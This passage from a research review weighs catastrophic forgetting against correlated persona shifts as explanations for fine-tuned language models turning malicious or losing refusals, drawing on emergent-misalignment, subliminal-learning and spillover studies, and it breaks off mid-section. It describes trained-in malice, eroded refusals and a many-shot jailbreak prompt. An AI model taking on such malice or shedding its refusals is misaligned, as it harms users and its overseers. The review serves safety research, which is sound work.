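shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / ‖v‖

Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified activation vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, and found that movement along a vector during fine-tuning predicts how much the corresponding trait changes. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors respond to instructions in the prompt, examples in the conversation and training data. Fine-tuning therefore seems to act on the same internal quantity as asking the model to play a part, as one would expect if both select a persona.

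The prediction is weaker evidence if the activations come from the fine-tuned model's own answers. The vector records the activations present while the model writes evil text, so a model that now writes evil text will have similar activations, whatever caused the change. Nadaf's version avoids this problem. He had the model write an answer under neutral instructions, then ran the same words through it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the words are the same, any difference in the activations reflects how the model represents the speaker.

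He repeated this in four unrelated fields, including code, and the resulting persona directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 would mean identical and chance would give less than 0.001. A lesson about code would need a shared representation of the speaker like this to affect answers on other subjects. Such overlap isn't unique to persona, since directions for writing style overlapped even more across the fields (0.801). But the persona directions lay mostly outside the style directions, so they don't just represent style.

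Nadaf started from a post-trained model, so he couldn't tell where the structure came from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could trace it using OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers have released copies from throughout its pretraining. Vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour became extractable at different times, the earliest after about 0.22% of pretraining. Those early vectors pointed only roughly the same way as the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3), yet adding them to the finished assistant's activations still brought out the corresponding traits. Post-training had weakened some of these traits without building new directions for them.

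Both results support the claim that personas come from pretraining, but they don't show that the traits within a persona are linked. A model could have a separate direction for every trait, with no tendency for a change in one to change another. Showing a correlated shift requires training one trait and tracking another trait's vector, or changing a trait's vector directly and checking which other traits change.

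### A change of character without a loss of ability

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can turn a model malicious while leaving its abilities intact. If so, damage is a poor explanation for the change. The paper proposes that character is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that can't be observed directly but affects many things that can. In this account, the model learns a character in fine-tuning, and that character affects every answer.

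One study had GPT-5 answer 6,000 user questions in each of three fields (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil, a sycophantic or a "hallucinating" assistant, the last of which confidently invents facts. It then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the answers. For comparison, it trained the same models on an existing set of incorrect advice with no particular character.

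The models trained on evil answers became malicious on a wide range of other questions, while their scores on the MMLU test of general knowledge hardly changed. Those trained on incorrect advice got worse in every group of subjects on MMLU but showed almost no misalignment. The malice in this experiment therefore can't be a by-product of lost ability. Su and colleagues also found that the evil answers moved the model much further along the evil vector than the incorrect advice did. This matches the difference in behaviour, although they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

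The experiment is less useful for showing that training one trait shifts another, because the evil answers were openly malicious. When asked about an ankle that hurts after cold showers, for example, the assistant says it hopes the pain will become chronic and recommends letting it fester. A model trained on such answers could be malicious elsewhere without any change in a trait it wasn't trained on. Insecure code is a better test because those answers express no ill will.

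The result for incorrect advice also fits poorly with the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues use wrong answers to medical questions to illustrate data that make a malicious Assistant more probable, but here wrong answers produced almost no malice. Nadaf, however, studied published versions of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained on other datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and those were broadly misaligned. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since Su and colleagues counted only explicit malice and the promotion of illegal or clearly unethical acts. The advice itself may explain the rest. Wrong advice can come from ignorance as well as malice, and a dataset that seems to come from an ignorant author should do less to make the Assistant malicious. The small shift along the evil vector gives this reading some independent support.

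### Data that suggest no character

Training can shift the Assistant's character only if the training answers are more likely from one character than from another. A careful assistant and a reckless one solve a school mathematics problem the same way, so the two probabilities in Bayes' rule are equal, and training on such problems should not change the model's estimate of the Assistant's character. Yet some models have lost many of their refusals after training on mathematics, and others after training on a hundred ordinary instructions.

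A defender of the trait-shift view can reply that examples without a single refusal portray an assistant that does whatever it is told, but this reply is weak for ordinary instructions, because few or none of them are requests that a careful assistant would refuse. Marks and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain a known attack, in which a long prompt shows the Assistant granting many harmful requests. A careful assistant would have refused those requests, so the prompt is overwhelming evidence that the Assistant grants every request. The reply is also much stronger for the "Absolutely Obedient Agent", because its name describes it as obedient.

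Associations from pretraining may also be a poor guide to refusal. Researchers who compare base and post-trained models find that most internal features carry over. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% were specific to the post-trained model. But such new features often relate to refusal and other behaviour that post-training adds. If the model learned refusal during post-training, using separate features, then fine-tuning could disable it without making the Assistant any less kind or honest.

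Training on harmless data sometimes causes broad misalignment as well as removing refusals. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a public forum and paired each with either its highest-voted or its lowest-voted human answer. Training on either set produced broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers produced more. That difference fits a trait shift, since bad answers suggest a worse author, but it is hard to see what character flaw the highest-voted answers would suggest. Similarly, Nadaf found that the first update on ordinary friendly chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on insecure code did. He has not established what the push common to both updates consists of.

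Fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this collapse from a shift of the Assistant towards harmful characters, and proposes an experiment to separate them. The experiment would train a model on harmful data while keeping its answers in other characters close to those of the base model. If the Assistant still became harmful, the shift would not depend on the collapse. If it did not, a kind of damage would explain the apparent change of character.

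*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the weakening of refusals, which can follow even benign training, as related to but distinct from emergent misalignment. Its benchmark reports refusal separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Marks and colleagues' view is compatible with this distinction, since they do not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does.

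## How published work confuses the two

A safety score alone can't show whether forgetting or a correlated trait shift caused a side effect, yet much published work relies on such a score to support one explanation or the other. Some researchers define forgetting so broadly that it includes any rise in harmful answers. Others assume forgetting, apply a remedy for it, and treat the remedy's success as confirmation. Still others infer a trait shift without ruling out forgetting.

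### Forgetting by definition

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, study models that comply with more harmful requests when they reason more. They fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4.1 score the models' answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale. The "misalignment rate", the share of answers that score 3 or more, rose by about 5 percentage points on average after training on GSM8K, a collection of multi-step problems.

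In analyzing these runs, Yan and colleagues treat the rise in misalignment itself as forgetting, "quantified as the change in misalignment rate". Under that definition, any rise counts as forgetting, so no experiment could show that a model gave more harmful answers for some other reason. They also write that emergent misalignment can be viewed as an instance of catastrophic forgetting, but the insecure-code model kept most of its refusals. Yet in their introduction they propose to "move beyond" forgetting as the explanation, and suggest that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons.

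One of their own results shows why the definition fails. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns step-by-step reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the misalignment rate of Qwen3-32B from 7.63% to 23.12%, a rise about three times as large as the average after training on GSM8K. Nobody had trained the model between the two measurements, so it can't have forgotten anything.

The neuron-level analysis is more informative. To find the neurons that refusal depends on, the team paired each harmful request with a reworded version that models would reliably refuse, then picked the neurons that the rewording activated most strongly. Setting these neurons to zero raised the misalignment rate by an average of 13.26%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. Zeroing the refusal neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18.19%, against 7.32% for random neurons, so refusal and mathematics seem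 to share some neurons.

Yan and colleagues then measured how much the activations for harmful requests shrank during training (δ_safe) and how much those for mathematics grew (δ_math). They combined the two in a score called the Reciprocal Activation Shift:

RAS = 2 · δ_safe · δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math)

This score is the harmonic mean of the shrinkage and the growth, so it is high only if both are high. In the four models tested, its correlation with the change in misalignment rate averaged 0.65, compared with 0.23 for the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues favour and 0.06 for the same score computed on random neurons. The correlation averaged only 0.08 for the shrinkage alone, which is the part closest to literal erasure, and 0.54 for the growth alone.

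These figures favour entanglement over plain erasure, but entanglement is compatible with forgetting. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' account, training on a new task damages performance on an old one because both tasks depend on the same weights. If the neuron results hold, they describe one way forgetting happens. The evidence is also weak, because each correlation is based on eight checkpoints from training on one dataset, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate.

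The comparisons between datasets point more towards a trait shift. Training the models only to copy information from the same problem texts hardly changed the misalignment rate (−0.05%, against +5.27% for the reasoning data). In another comparison, GPT-4o-mini rewrote worked solutions in two versions of similar length. One version cut corners, for instance by looking for easy confirmation of a first idea or only partly following the instructions, while the other avoided these habits. The corner-cutting solutions contained no harmful information and did not lead to wrong answers, yet training on them raised the misalignment rate in all eight models. Training on the other version lowered it in five.

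If a habit of cutting corners spread from mathematics to harmful requests, that would be a correlated trait shift. But in Qwen3-4B, the corner-cutting solutions also produced larger changes in both sets of activations, so they may simply have disturbed the model more. Calling every rise forgetting hides the fact that Yan and colleagues have some evidence for each explanation.

### Forgetting by assumption

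Other researchers use the usual definition of forgetting but don't test whether it applies. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) open *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* by calling the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning "a phenomenon known as catastrophic forgetting". They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and mixed in up to 1,000 safety examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, the harm score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with 150 refusals of harmful requests spread evenly over the kinds of harm.

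That is useful to anyone who has to pay for safety examples, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because examples of refusal teach refusal even to a model that has never refused anything. This may be what happened here. Pham and colleagues call their starting model "LLaMA 2 7B" without specifying the chat version. Meta's base model has the same name, and it would have had no safety training to forget.

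Alssum and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning weakens safety through forgetting. They found that continual learning methods kept attack success rates down, and took this as confirming that the methods mitigate "safety forgetting". The results confirm that the methods work, but the description of the problem as forgetting comes from the initial assumption.

The method they recommend, Dark Experience Replay, shows why success is weak evidence. It stores a small set B of harmful prompts x, together with the raw output scores z that the safe model gave for each. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

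λ · E_{(x,z)∼B} [ ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² ]

Here f_θ(x) is the current model's output scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with any departure from the old outputs, whatever the reason. It keeps refusal in place when the new data would otherwise overwrite it. It also opposes turning the Assistant into a character that does whatever it is told, because such a character would answer the stored prompts differently. Both explanations predict that the method will work, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

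Learning without Forgetting, another of the methods, is even less selective. It keeps the model's final internal states on the customer's data close to the old ones, so it restrains every kind of change that shows up there. Alssum and colleagues also tested three of the methods on data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. All three again did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the team acknowledges that forgetting is not the only threat in this case.

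A remedy can distinguish the two explanations only if it should work under one and fail under the other. Examples of honest, careful conduct that contain no harmful requests might be such a remedy. They should help against a shift of character but do much less to restore refusals that training has overwritten.

The continual-learning framing is still in use as of October 2026. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to models that learn three tasks in turn, in all six possible orders. The effect of training order is better evidence about the cause of a side effect than the success of a remedy. The paper cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. If fine-tuning were only Bayesian updating on evidence about the Assistant's character, the order of the examples should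 make no difference. An order effect is therefore evidence for forgetting, or at least against the literal form of the persona selection model.

### A change of character without a test for erasure

Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe a short course project in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum much used by AI safety researchers. They wanted to know whether training a misaligned model on optimistic writing about AI would make it behave better. Their idea was that a model trained on good expectations of AI might come to meet them, making alignment self-fulfilling.

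Tennant and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model on dangerous medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions and got simple facts wrong, such as saying that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Next, they trained it on 1,600 questions and answers that a language model had written from six optimistic blog posts about AI. Misalignment and factual errors both fell back to about their original levels.

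A reader objected that there was no run on general text unrelated to AI. Such training might have had the same effect, because the last stage may only have made the model forget its harmful training. If so, the optimism about AI would have contributed nothing.

This objection is serious because the second training was long enough to overwrite much of the first. The second training made four passes over 1,600 examples, for a total of 6,400, while the first made only one pass over the medical data, whose size the post gives as 5,660 examples in one place and 2,752 in another.

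The recovery of factual accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. Optimistic essays about AI don't teach a model who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which suggests that the effects of the medical training had worn off. But a model that had become a sincere assistant again would also stop inventing authors. The team repeated the procedure with insecure code, but training on that code had barely misaligned the Llama model, so there was little misalignment to repair.

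Tennant and colleagues list "How unique is this effect to the AI optimism data?" as an open problem. Answering it would take one more run, in which the same misaligned model trains for just as long on questions and answers about, say, gardening. The effect of the optimistic content would be how much further misalignment fell with the optimism data than with the gardening data, which could be zero.

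A missing comparison can also undermine the opposite conclusion. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, also on LessWrong, describes GPT-4o fine-tuned on the insecure code. Its answers were oddly informal, and when a Muslim woman asked what it thought of God, it replied as a Muslim. The original GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated such answers as far more likely than its own to come from a human. The post concludes that fine-tuning had broken the controls added in post-training, and one commenter called this a simple case of catastrophic forgetting.

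Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, replied that the important comparison was with the secure-code and educational control models. If those models also sound more human, a general return to the base model can't explain why only the insecure-code model became misaligned. The post includes some evidence for this point, since the secure-code model had lost coherence without becoming misaligned.

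Ruling out erasure does not establish that the model has a new persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea that the model acquires an "evil persona". It reports that fine-tuned models give more evil answers to prompts that the base model represents as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. Harmful behaviour could therefore spread to new prompts because they resemble the training data, without a change in the Assistant's character as a whole.

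### What a paper should report

Besides the rate of harmful answers before and after training, researchers who want to claim either cause should report at least the following:

1. The scores of the starting model and, if one is available, its base model, along with what safety training the starting model had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After training on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so a loss of refusals can't be the explanation there.

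2. The result of a matched benign control. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, four models answered a moral questionnaire repeatedly while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, the consistency of their repeated answers fell by 75% on average. This looks like an effect of harmful data until one learns that it fell by 60% after training on secure code. If the claim is that some training cures misalignment, the control should be training on unrelated text.

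3. Separate scores for ability, coherence and refusal, as in the benchmark that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces. A misalignment score can mix in incoherence, and it can shift substantially when researchers change the judge or the threshold, even if the answers stay the same. Papers should therefore specify both.

4. How far each fine-tune moved the model, for example as a KL divergence on a common set of prompts. Otherwise the dataset that seems to teach a bad character may only be the one that disturbed the model most.

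A claim of forgetting also needs evidence that the model moved back towards an earlier state. Zhang and colleagues, who say only that emergent misalignment "may also be entangled with" forgetting, looked for such evidence by comparing narrowly fine-tuned models with the pretrained model, question by question. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, all seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model. Across questions, their scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the pretrained model's, which suggests that they inherited some behaviour from pretraining but did not simply return to the pretrained state.

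To attribute a side effect to a trait shift, researchers need to show that an untrained trait changed more than it did in the benign control. They also need independent evidence, preferably from before the fine-tuning, that this trait is associated with the trained one.

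## Whether the two explanations differ at the level of the weights

A sceptic could object that the two explanations differ only in name. Fine-tuning only changes the weights, and a side effect occurs when the changed weights also affect other behaviour. People call the side effect forgetting if the model stops refusing and a trait shift if it becomes cruel.

Some of the theory supports this objection. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) defines forgetting as the squared change in a network's outputs on the old task, summed over test inputs. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) defines spillover as half the average of the same squared change. It offers its theory as a possible explanation of emergent misalignment and of the model that began answering as if it were in the nineteenth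 century after learning archaic bird names. So nearly the same quantity measures forgetting in one paper and a change of persona in the other. Neither definition requires the model to get worse, so Doan and colleagues' measure counts even an improved answer on the old task as forgetting.

### One formula for both

Let s_B be the model's score on trait B, L the training loss and η the step size. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by Δθ = −η∇L. If the step is small, the score changes by about

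Δs_B ≈ ∇s_B · Δθ = −η · (∇s_B · ∇L)

A gradient lists how fast a quantity grows as each weight increases. The inner product in brackets multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product is large when B depends on the same weights that the training changes, and zero when B depends on none of them. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) includes a case where it is exactly zero, because the old and new image-recognition tasks used separate rows of weights in the network's last layer.

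Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use the same inner product with two losses in place of a score and a loss. They call it transfer when the inner product is positive, so that learning one example also improves the other, and interference or forgetting when it is negative, so that learning one example unlearns the other. A trait shift would then be transfer to a trait nobody wanted to train. At this level the sceptic is right, since forgetting and trait shift differ only in the sign of the inner product.

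A toy model with two weights illustrates the formula. Suppose the score on trait A is the first weight, and the score on trait B is 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second. The gradients are (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B. The smallest edit that raises A by 1 is (1, 0), and it also raises B by 0.6. The edit (−0.8, 0.6) is just as long, but it changes B by 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The side effect on B therefore depends on how far the weights move along B's gradient, not on how far they move overall. This may be why Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

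The second edit lowers A by 0.8, so it doesn't help someone who wants to raise A. The edit (1, −0.75) raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, but it is 25% longer than (1, 0). Gradient descent on A will not find it, because A's gradient with respect to the second weight is zero. This is a simple version of the claim by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one.

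Suppose instead that B's gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). The edit (1, 0) then lowers B by 0.6 rather than raising it by 0.6, but the squared change is 0.36 in both cases. Like the KL divergence, a measure built on squared changes doesn't show whether a model has gained or lost a trait.

### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions some spillover is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns the tangent space of the fine-tuning examples, which contains every direction in weight space that one can build by combining the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. Gradient descent on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely within this space. The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how much such movements affect the outputs on some other set of inputs x:

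γ² = min over v in the tangent space of E_x[ ‖J_x v‖² ] / ‖v‖²

Here J_x v is the change in the output on x when the weights move by v, to a first approximation. If γ is above zero, every direction available to the fine-tuning changes the model's outputs on the other inputs. The theorem then states that

½ · E_x[ ‖f_after(x) − f_before(x)‖² ] ≥ c · (γ · ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

The left side is the spillover. On the right, r₀ is the gap between the model's original outputs on the fine-tuning examples and the wanted ones, σ is the most that a movement of length 1 can change those outputs, and c is a constant. (The formula omits a scaling factor for the outputs, which one may set to 1.)

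When the outputs depend linearly on the weights, closing a gap of size ‖r₀‖ requires moving the weights by at least ‖r₀‖/σ. The weights move within the tangent space, where each unit of movement produces a root-mean-square change of at least γ in the other outputs, so those outputs must change by at least γ‖r₀‖/σ. In the toy model, a single training example with gradient (1, 0) makes the tangent space a line, and γ is 0.6. Closing a gap of 1 moves B by 0.6, and the spillover is half the square of that change, or 0.18. Most of the proof shows that the errors stay small when the model isn't linear.

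The theorem assumes gradient descent on a squared loss, whereas language models usually train on the log-probability of the wanted answer. It also assumes that the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change. Finally, it needs few examples, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect, and adding examples adds directions. If the toy model had a second training example with gradient (0, 1), the tangent space would be the whole plane. That includes (−0.8, 0.6), along which B doesn't move, so γ would drop to zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing, even though the actual edit might still move B.

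The assumption about few examples is hard to meet for a language model, because the model has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary at every position. If 6,000 answers average 200 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, training has to fit 120 billion outputs, more than the number of weights in a 32-billion-parameter model. Many of those outputs are nearly redundant, so the argument may still hold approximately, but the theorem as proved doesn't cover the insecure-code experiment.

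Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of artificial inputs, fine-tuned it on a few relabeled examples from one population, and measured spillover, which is how much its outputs changed on the other population. Each population lay close to its own six-dimensional subspace, and the team varied how many of the six directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in the linear model rose from about 0.003 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six shared. In the attention model it rose from 0.006 to 0.149.

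Penalizing movement away from the original weights reduced that movement considerably, but large overlap still produced large spillover. The toy model may explain why, since a penalty on the edit's length could shrink it from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), halving both the side effect and the gain in A.

They also argue that closeness between inputs doesn't explain spillover, because spillover grew when they moved the second population further from the fine-tuning examples. This argument is less convincing because they moved the population by making its inputs larger. In a linear model, a given edit changes the output in proportion to the size of the input, so spillover would have grown for that reason alone. The result also doesn't contradict *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, which measured distance in the model's own representations.

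Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their account in real language models needs a more detailed study. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues found that when the activations for training and evaluation prompts shared more directions, fine-tuning shifted them more similarly, at least at the last token of the prompt.

### Where the formula falls short

The first-order formula gives zero for any behaviour that the model has already learned as well as possible, because the gradient vanishes at an optimum. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from this case. If the model is optimal for some skill, such as refusing harmful requests, a small edit Δθ makes it worse by about

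½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information that also appears in elastic weight consolidation. This quantity is never negative, so the skill can only get worse or stay the same.

The two explanations differ mathematically in what happens when one reverses the edit. In the toy model, changing the edit from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) turns B's rise of 0.6 into a fall of 0.6, whereas a skill at its optimum would get worse after either edit. One could test this by training two copies of a model, one towards a trait and one away from it. A side effect that reverses suggests that the traits are linked, while a loss in both runs suggests forgetting. The test can't be strict, because it assumes that the skill starts at its optimum. Real models are rarely optimal at anything, and Springer and colleagues call the assumption idealised.

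They also ask why harmless training should move the weights along the sensitive directions at all. If 100 directions out of a billion mattered for refusal, only about a ten-millionth of a random edit's squared length would lie along them. They answer that the gradient changes as the weights move, so it can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. Under their conditions, the damage early in training has a lower bound that grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies that bound by 16.

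Their experiments tested whether overlap predicts harm, but not the fourth-power law. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and used the Fisher information to score how much each change in the weights overlapped with the directions that matter for safety. When training updated all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and most of the harmless datasets scored much lower. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to how harmful the model became.

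The result for full fine-tuning gives the sceptic some further support. The score is derived from the mathematics of forgetting, yet it flags bad medical and financial advice, which other researchers use to produce emergent misalignment. A high score shows that training disturbed something important to safety, but not whether the model lost its refusals or took on a worse character.

Other experiments also raise doubts about the formula. A common explanation for lost refusals is that a few unusual examples have gradients that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues found that such examples are enough to break safety but aren't necessary. The inner product is also symmetric, so training A should move B about as much as training B moves A. Hunter and colleagues found that predictions based on this symmetry had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning,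 but 0.56 with the spillover from reinforcement learning. Their experiments involved many training steps and scores from a judge model, so they aren't a clean test of a formula for one small step.

### Why two traits overlap

Even where the formula works, it doesn't explain why two behaviours depend on the same weights. The model may have learned from its pretraining text that people who sabotage code also tend to lie. Or the two behaviours may share weights by accident, because of the weights' random initial values or because the model has to represent many things with limited capacity. The side effect would be a correlated trait shift only if the link was learned.

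Accidental links do occur in language models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, studied cases where a "teacher" model passes a preference to a "student" through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a copy of Gemma 2B and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B a preference for some animal and had each write 30,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of each model, trained on those lists, then named the animal more often when asked about its preferences.

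The link between animals and numbers could be learned. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights before making the two copies. Noise should obscure learned links but add to accidental ones. With the noise, the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama, so accidental links probably cause much of the effect, though the test doesn't show that they cause all of it.

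This would also explain why the teacher and student need the same starting weights. A model with different starting weights would have different accidental links, so the same numbers would not be linked to the same animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives this for a single training step. If two models start from the same weights, their outputs respond identically to small changes in those weights, so imitating the teacher also moves the student towards what the teacher learned.

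There is some evidence that the link between a hidden trait and a training task lasts beyond one training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a small digit-recognition network and found that the gradients for the trait and the task stayed weakly aligned throughout training, which helped cause the trait to transfer. The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), transfer occurred reliably in LoRA training with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transfer, so the training loss alone did not predict whether transfer would occur.

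These results suggest a way to separate learned links from accidental ones, though this is an inference and not a finding of the papers. Models that start from different random weights but train on similar text should learn similar associations. If training for A raises B through such an association, it should do so in most of those models. An accidental link need not have the same sign in every model, so training for A might raise B in one and lower it in another.

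If a model has learned to associate trait A with trait B, prompting it to display A should also bring out B. A prompt changes no weights, so it can't overwrite anything. If B does appear, the two traits were linked before any fine-tuning.

Neither check is enough by itself. Forgetting can recur across models, because nearly all chat models have learned to refuse some requests and can lose that behaviour. Accidental links can sometimes act through a prompt, as seems to have happened when Hadley and Gultepe used prompts to give their teacher models a favourite animal. A link that passes both checks is probably learned, but fine-tuning could still have produced the side effect in some other way.

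Hunter and colleagues found that spillover from supervised fine-tuning agreed fairly well across models (rank correlation of 0.71) and with spillover from system prompts (0.58). But drift, which doesn't depend on the trained trait, predicted the fine-tuning spillover as well as the prompts did. Two of their three models are Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. Because one descends from the other, they could share accidental links as well as learned ones. Agreement with the third model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, is better evidence of a learned association because that model comes from a different family.

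## Whether the side effect depends on what was trained

The most direct way to compare the two explanations is to keep the amount of training fixed and vary its content. The side effects should stay much the same if forgetting causes them, but change with the trained trait if a correlated trait shift does.

### Three parts of a measured change

For one model and one amount of training, the spillover from a trained trait A to an untrained trait B is the sum of three parts:

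S(A → B) = G(B) + T(A → B) + ε

G(B) is the generic part, the change in B that any fine-tune of this kind and size would cause. T(A → B) is the part specific to training A. The last term, ε, is error from randomness in training, randomness in the model's answers, and inconsistent judging. Forgetting should appear mainly in G and a trait shift mainly in T, although neither match is exact.

Researchers can estimate G by training the same model on neutral data with the same settings (a matched benign control), or by training copies of it towards many different traits and averaging the effects on B. This average, which Hunter and colleagues call drift, equals G only if the trait-specific effects cancel out, with as much of the training pushing B up as down. Subtracting G from the measured spillover leaves T + ε. Separating T from ε takes repeated runs on the same data with different random seeds,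 because only ε changes from run to run.

The error can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B on the Dolly instructions, changing only the random seed. After four passes over the data, the share of unsafe requests that a copy fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Someone who had trained one model on each of two datasets could easily have mistaken a gap that large for an effect of the data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked for error by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found no difference. Most of the noise came from the model's answers rather than the judge, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

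Traits also shift during neutral training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on number sequences and other data with no intended preference for any animal. Their probability of naming a given animal still rose, fell or briefly spiked, and fluctuated more for animals that started with a higher probability (r = 0.87 for the number sequences). The larger fluctuations for these animals may be partly arithmetic, because a small change d in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) · d, which is nearly proportional to p when p is small. Measuring in log-odds removes that effect, but a researcher still needs the neutral run as a baseline.

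### Twenty-four traits and a neutral run

In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues applied this design to 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. They prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions for each trait. Each question had two reference answers, one that showed the trait strongly and one that showed it weakly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of these answers. Training on answers written for one trait can easily teach a model another, so the team scored every answer on all 24 traits and replaced questions whose two answers also differed on several other traits.

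The team induced each trait in four ways, using a system prompt that asked for it, eight example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the 50 strong answers, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) with the judge's score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though the team did not run every method on every model. The analysis excludes 24 of the 240 runs because they did not move their intended trait by at least 0.2 on the team's scale. For the neutral comparison, the team trained three copies of each model on datasets of the same form that taught "nothing in particular".

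The scale is in log-odds. A mark of s out of 100 from the judge becomes

log( q / (1 − q) ), with q = (s + 0.5) / 101

before the team averages over the test questions. A rise from 90 to 95 therefore counts about three and a half times as much as a rise from 50 to 55.

To find out what the spillover depends on, Hunter and colleagues tried to predict it. For every pair of traits in every model, they compared the measured effect of supervised training with several forecasts.

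| Forecast of how supervised training on A changes B | Rank correlation with the measured change |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on A in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for A, same model | 0.58 |
| Drift, the average effect on B of training the other traits, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning towards A, same model | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
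| Neutral runs, same model | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |

Because the forecasts from drift and from the neutral runs ignore what A is, they predict nearly the same change in B whether the training was for narcissism or for cooperation. They still do fairly well, so the generic part of the side effect must be substantial. But some of the spillover depends on the trained trait, and this holds in more than one model. If all of it were generic, another model could hardly give a better forecast than the average of the same model's own runs, yet the other models reached 0.71, against 0.58 for drift.

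This doesn't show that the models had learned to associate the traits before the fine-tuning. All three models were trained on the same examples, which may contain incidental hints about other traits despite the filtering. Hunter and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate properties of the models from properties of the data.

The runs with example answers in the prompt provide a little evidence on this question. In the base model, the effects of eight examples correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.67, compared with only 0.16 in the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B. Forgetting can't explain the pattern of effects from the prompts, because the base model has no post-training to lose and a prompt changes no weights. The correlation may still partly reflect a generic effect, since both methods expose the model to answers written mostly by Claude.

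There is better evidence for a structured specific part in a factor analysis, a method for finding groups of traits that rise and fall together. The team took the 19 traits that correspond most closely to human personality and subtracted each method's average effect, which removes the drift. Three groups remained in all three models:

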